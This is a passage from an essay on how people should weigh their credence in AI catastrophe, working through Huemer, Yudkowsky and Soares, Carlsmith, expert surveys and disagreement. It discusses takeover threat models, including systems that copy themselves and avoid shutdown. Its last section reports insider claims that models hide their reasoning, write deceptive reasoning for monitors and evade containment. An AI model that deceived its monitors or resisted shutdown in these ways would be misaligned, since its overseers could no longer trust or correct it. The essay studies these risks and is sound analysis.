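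The games are consistent with Huemer's general point that a large enough advantage defeats any amount of skill, but he misjudged how large it has to be. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that when the program gave up its queen for a knight, an even larger handicap, only one of the grandmasters who tried a series of fast games won the series. These results make the necessary advantage only a little easier to judge in the case of AI, because the program's developers had learned from hundreds of thousands of earlier games. A system trying to escape human control could not rehearse against humanity and start again after each defeat, and people could not rehearse against it either.

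Results about AI progress are more direct evidence about catastrophe, because they bear on the premise that very capable systems will exist. Suppose Ben's 2 per cent came from a 10 per cent chance that systems far more capable than people will exist this century, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. If recent progress persuades him to raise the 10 per cent to 80 per cent, his credence in catastrophe should rise to 16 per cent, unless he also changes his mind about what such systems would do. Ana's 60 per cent might come from a 90 per cent chance of such systems and a two-thirds chance of catastrophe if they exist. Even certainty that they will exist would raise her credence only to 67 per cent, because she already expected the progress.

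In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the members of its expert panel who forecast AI progress most accurately and see what they believe about other topics. If those forecasters largely agreed about catastrophe, and had not simply learned their view from one another, Ana and Ben would have some reason to move towards that view. But the forecasters' record would mostly concern what AI systems can do, and Ana and Ben also disagree about what such systems would do with those abilities and whether people could stop them.

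## The convictions that AI catastrophe is likely and that it is unlikely

Ana and Ben are invented, but real people have publicly defended convictions like theirs. Michael Huemer is a good first example because he holds that if something seems true to you, that is a reason to believe it, and AI catastrophe seems unlikely to him.

### Huemer's discount for disaster predictions

Huemer wrote *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* in 2023, after readers urged him to take the danger more seriously. He argues there from failed predictions, not from how unlikely catastrophe seems. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Huemer adds that people have a long history of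 raising false alarms about disasters of all kinds. He infers that the human mind is biased towards predicting disaster, and advises readers to discount such predictions, including any they "feel inclined to make" themselves.

This advice is consistent with phenomenal conservatism, because the record of false alarms is a defeater for a feeling like Ana's. But the discount can only bring the likelihood ratio of her feeling closer to 1. The ratio would fall below 1 only if people were more likely to feel alarmed when no disaster was coming than when one was, and a list of false alarms does not show that. So the discount moves Ana back towards the credence she would have without the feeling, not towards Ben's.

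The record is also less reassuring than it looks. Simon and Newell were wrong about the dates, but a computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic has used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Every prediction of human extinction that people can look back on must have failed, since nobody would have survived to record a success. Predictions about disasters that people could survive are a fairer sample, and their record is mixed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite dangers that people wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The reviewer answers with Malthus's predictions about population, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's former claim that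 nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but grants that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

Huemer's positive case consists mostly of analogies. He says that people are much smarter than ants but haven't tried to exterminate them, and that people with high IQs are less inclined to harm others than people with low IQs. A genius locked in a cell doesn't escape from less intelligent guards, and a chess program that starts without a knight loses to the world champion. He also argues that a machine without consciousness has no desires, and so would be unlikely to stumble on the long and specific series of actions needed to kill everyone. One of his readers objects that he is confusing consciousness with the pursuit of goals. The objection seems right, and Huemer's own chess example helps to show why. AlphaZero finds the few winning moves among an enormous number of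 possible ones, even though on Huemer's view it has no desires.

Yudkowsky uses ants to support the opposite conclusion. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes him as saying that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants". Both men are right about ants, since people have not wiped them out but do destroy their heaps without a thought. To apply the comparison, we would need to know whether humanity would be more like ants in general, which are too numerous and scattered to be worth removing, or more like one heap on a valuable plot of land. Neither man can learn that from ants, so each has probably chosen the half of the analogy that fits what he already expected.

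Huemer's conviction is also milder than his title suggests. He concedes that people have often treated weaker tribes and animals terribly, but replies that designers should model AI on the best people they know. He thinks even a small chance of extinction justifies precautions, and he is glad that researchers are working on them. Still, he thinks advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it.

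Huemer later argued in *Is AI Over-Hyped?* that AI is over-hyped. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who has read all of Huemer's philosophy and admires it, replied in *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, systems that can do four hours of work would progress to a working month of 160 hours in about three years. The number of AI models that companies can run at once has also grown 25-fold a year. He concludes that there is a real chance of AI transforming the world soon, but he is sceptical that this will end in doom. People often conflate the conviction that AI will transform the world with the conviction that it will end in doom. Someone to whom talk of catastrophe seems absurd should ask whether the power of future systems seems absurd or the harm does, because trends like these bear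 mainly on the power.

### Near-certainty and 2.6 per cent

Yudkowsky told the New York Times reporter who profiled him in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* that there was a 99.5 per cent chance of AI killing the reporter. He and Soares write in their book that it is "an easy call" that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They argue that training gives a system goals its makers did not choose. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and a far more intelligent version would pursue those things in ways nobody intended. It would not need to hate people to kill them because, as Huemer quotes Yudkowsky, your body is "made out of atoms that it could use for something else."

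Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Max Harms, who works at Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, lays out the five estimates behind that figure. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 90 per cent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training will fail to make them safe, 30 per cent that better methods will fail too, 40 per cent that people will not shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that the systems could then defeat humanity. Multiplied together, these give about 2.6 per cent. He gives another 8 per cent to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. He calls himself "a rosy optimist" by the standards of those who have studied the subject, but still finds his figure appalling.

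Harms objects that dividing a story into stages can make almost anything look improbable, because people tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage and overlook other routes to the same outcome. The same method can just as easily make disaster look likely. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99 per cent chance feels about right for each year, the chance of disaster at some point is 63 per cent. The 2.6 per cent estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. If the three middle figures rise from 30, 30 and 40 per cent to 50, 50 and 60, and the last from 80 to 90, the product is 12 per cent. All of these figures are judgments about unprecedented situations, so Bentham's Bulldog has replaced one large intuition with five smaller ones. This is still an improvement, because a critic can now say which of the five is wrong.

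The same standard applies to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Lawfare's review of their book lists three questions they leave open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. A high estimate of the risk requires unfavourable answers to all three. Harms largely accepts that the book cannot justify their confidence. He thinks a reader who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because the two became pessimistic after years of looking for solutions and finding none.

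Those years are evidence, but their strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a safe method is within reach, and that if one is, the institute's researchers had a 30 per cent chance of finding it by now. Their failure is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely if no such method is within reach as if one is, and the probability that none is rises only from 50 to 59 per cent. For the failure alone to raise it to near 99 per cent, the search would have to have been almost certain to find a method if one was within reach.

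### A gut that lags behind

Some people's gut feelings about AI risk conflict with their considered views. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first heard about the risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to work on the subject, but he still could not imagine the danger. When he asked a colleague how to picture AI killing everyone, the colleague replied "whirling knives". On a gut level he still expected normal life, and at first he took this as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

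He now gives that sign less weight because his gut has since reacted to events he expected. He expected language models to improve quickly, yet he felt surprised when he used the new ones. When he read about researchers who had put 25 artificial characters into a simulated town, the idea that he lives in a simulation suddenly felt more plausible. But he had been almost sure that someone would build such a town, and a friend had told him so months before. If a feeling changes when a fully expected event occurs, it did not reflect what the person already knew. This is a defeater for many people's sense of safety, including Ben's if catastrophe seems far-fetched to him mainly because he cannot picture it.

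Carlsmith connects such feelings with the rule that earlier set a minimum for Ben's credence. Under this rule, a person's current credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent but thinks there is an even chance that they will put it at 10 per cent once they have seen more powerful systems. Even if their credence would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 per cent, so their credence should already be at least 5 per cent. To stay at 1 per cent, they can allow at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 30 million can allow at most a 1 in 300,000 chance of ever reaching 1 per cent.

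The rule constrains pessimists equally. Yudkowsky, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent, can think it at most 5 per cent likely that he will ever give humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival. If Ana thinks it 80 per cent likely that she will have calmed down and lowered her credence to 30 per cent by 2035, her credence today can be at most 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100, or 44 per cent, so her current 60 per cent is too high.

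People can still predict which way their views will move. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign on the bank telling them so. The passengers should expect to see no sign and to raise their estimate to 10 per cent. They have made a mistake only if their estimate jumps to 50 per cent when the sign fails to appear, because they had already allowed for its absence. Similarly, someone who thinks that very powerful AI is likely but probably harmless should expect to grow slightly more worried as such systems arrive.

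In 2021 Carlsmith published an estimate of 5 per cent for catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of about 8 per cent if the systems arrive. When he imagined facing such machines, he realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8 per cent risk warranted, and he soon more than doubled his original estimate.

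The rule shows only that two opinions conflict, and a person can resolve the conflict by changing either. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem likely once the plane takes off, but she should not raise her estimate before then, because her later fear will not be a response to evidence. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, which is reasonable when the question is what the systems can do. But emotional reactions to a risk depend heavily on how vivid it is, so part of the alarm he foresees may come just from having the machine in front of him. Ben should therefore adjust his estimate now for what he expects to learn from the next generation of systems, not for how he expects to feel.

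### The same test for both convictions

People who argue about AI often explain away the other side's beliefs. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that each stage of Yudkowsky's career seems to have rested on "some dramatic and confident belief" about technology. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, compares expecting an imminent AI revolution to waiting for the rapture. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, attributes the behaviour of AI companies to "ideological commitments" and calls their staff "far too weird". Yudkowsky's record is a defeater for any estimate that rests on his. The other two explanations undercut a belief only if people would have held it whether or not it was true, and being strange or resembling a religion doesn't establish that.

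Confidence in safety may have similar explanations. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Respondents from industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Industry respondents earn their living from AI products and safety researchers from studying AI's dangers, so self-interest could explain either group's answer. The samples were small, with 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed replied.

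Field found that experts' opinions formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can always switch off. Others see it as an agent that will come to seek control and its own survival. The first group knew less about safety research. One topic in that research is "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew little about it, 41 per cent agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

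The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The correlation between knowing about "instrumental convergence" (the idea that most goals make power useful) and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. When Field gave the experts a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed, whether the passage argued for the danger or was a news story that never mentioned it. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, which should count against their view if ignorance of safety research counts against the optimists'.

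| Possible defeater | For "catastrophe is likely" | For "catastrophe is unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts | People have often predicted disasters that did not happen | Forecasters, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress |
| Feeling | Dread hardly changes with probability | Hope does not either, and the gut expects normal life |
| Interests and company | Safety researchers work on the danger and mix with others who do | AI developers profit from the technology and mix with others who do |
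| Knowledge | Often weaker on machine learning | Often weaker on safety research |
| Argument | Several things must go wrong | Several safeguards must work |

The defeaters for the two convictions need not be equally strong. Mistaken forecasts of AI progress, for instance, concern AI itself, while most false alarms concern other technologies. But a person who accepts a defeater for one conviction needs a reason to reject the corresponding defeater for the other. Huemer discounts feelings of alarm but does not similarly discount feelings of safety, though he could have cited the ignored warnings about leaded petrol as evidence for doing so. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone with the opposite double standard, who would accept experimental results as grounds for concern but only a priori arguments as grounds for comfort. If a frightening laboratory result should raise Ana's credence in catastrophe,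 a reassuring result should lower it, provided the experiment could have had a frightening result.

### Learning that others disagree

Ana and Ben can both be justified on Huemer's principle, but each also has to consider that an equally well-informed person has the opposite impression.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with these opposing convictions. Eleven were experts worried about AI and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, writing and talking to each other, with a median of 80 hours' work for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of those whose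 estimates changed did not attribute the change to the arguments.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A strong crux for both groups was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Another informative crux was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds, so many participants evidently treated the opinions of people they respected as evidence.

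The sceptics and the worried group had similar long-term expectations. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

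Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but a reader of their post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's account of its own position, that survival requires many things to go right. Each side may therefore have thought that the other's story needed a long run of luck. Reasons alone are unlikely to settle which outcome to treat as the default, and this may be where gut convictions have the most influence.

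Public argument shows a similar pattern. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. When an optimist and a pessimist disagreed about existential risk, about two thirds of their basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, 19 per cent concerned present facts and 11 per cent concerned values. Across this and other subjects, 76 per cent of the guests' conclusions about AI depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models had to infer those premises, so the figure depends on how accurately they did so, though human reviewers accepted nearly all of a sample. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, presumably because these seemed too obvious to mention, and they disagreed about causal claims more than any other kind.

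So people do not change their beliefs much, but perhaps they should. *Conciliationism* is the view that it is rational to modify one's beliefs on learning that others disagree. Its opponents reply that a person who judged the evidence correctly may stand firm. This is a plausible defence of a belief that rests on a good argument, but it helps Ana less, because she admits that her reasons do not explain how strongly she feels. In the earlier example, Ana's arguments supported a credence of 0.2 and her feeling raised it to 0.6, while Ben's arguments supported 0.1 and his feeling lowered it to 0.02. If they treat the two feelings as equally good evidence, the feelings roughly cancel out. Ana then returns to about 0.2 and Ben to about 0.1, and they can focus on the arguments they still disagree about.

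Splitting the difference works badly, especially when one party is nearly certain. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that existing conciliatory rules give the wrong results in such cases. Suppose Ben, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, meets a stranger who puts it at 99.9999 per cent. If they take the geometric average of their odds, Ben's estimate rises to more than 99 per cent. Under the same rule, Ana's estimate would fall from 60 per cent to about 1 in 4,500 if she met someone who put the risk at 1 in 30 million. In both cases, people gain more influence as their confidence becomes less reasonable.

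Mulligan favours a Bayesian approach, which can allow for differences in competence and for opinions that are not independent. Ben would ask how much more often people like the stranger express such certainty when a catastrophe is coming than when none is. If they do so twice as often, his credence rises from 2 to 3.9 per cent, even if the stranger's stated probability moves closer to 100 per cent. Ana should treat the confident optimist the same way.

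### Fears inside the laboratories

Ben can check everything Ana has read, but people outside AI companies cannot check all the evidence available to staff who work on unreleased models. Mills reports that more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described employees who no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. According to these sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

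Someone can fear that a model is too dangerous to release without believing that AI catastrophe is likely. A company might reasonably withhold a system because criminals could use it to break into banks. But the insiders' fears are still relevant to Ana's and Ben's credences, because most arguments for catastrophe include the premise that people cannot control powerful systems, and the fears bear on that premise.

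How much they should count depends first on how independent they are. Suppose 24 insiders are worried, and each is 1.2 times as likely to be worried if a catastrophe is coming than if none is. If they formed their views separately, the combined ratio is 1.2^24, or about 80, which raises a credence of 5 per cent to 81 per cent. If they all took their view from the same alarming meeting, the ratio is still 1.2 and the credence rises to 5.9 per cent. Colleagues at two companies who see the same tests and talk to each other are likely to be much closer to the second case. Mills's sources were describing a debate, so the number of sources is not the number of frightened employees. Unworried employees also have less reason to speak to a reporter.

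Incentives could make statements by employees at AI companies more or less credible. Staff who own shares lose money if their employer holds back a product, which makes their warnings more credible. Some have given up more than that by leaving in protest, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes. On the other hand, saying that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its power. Newport finds the employees' statements absurd, but anyone who dismisses them because of the culture they come from should also discount reassurances from people at the same companies.

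Insiders draw different conclusions from what they see. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. An outsider who counted only the alarmed insiders would be choosing evidence to suit a conclusion. So would one who counted only official statements, since Mills's sources fear that executives will put profit before safety.

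The staff's observations are more valuable than their feelings about them. Someone who works with a model every day gets quick feedback about whether it cheats or evades its monitors, so their unease about a particular system may reflect skill, as a nurse's unease about an infant does. They have had no such practice in judging whether humanity will survive. Ana and Ben should therefore give more weight to the report that models hide their reasoning than to any employee's estimate of doom. While the test results remain secret, the employees' fear is one of the few signs outsiders have of them. If the companies published the results, the fear would be further evidence only of things the staff had noticed but could not put into words.
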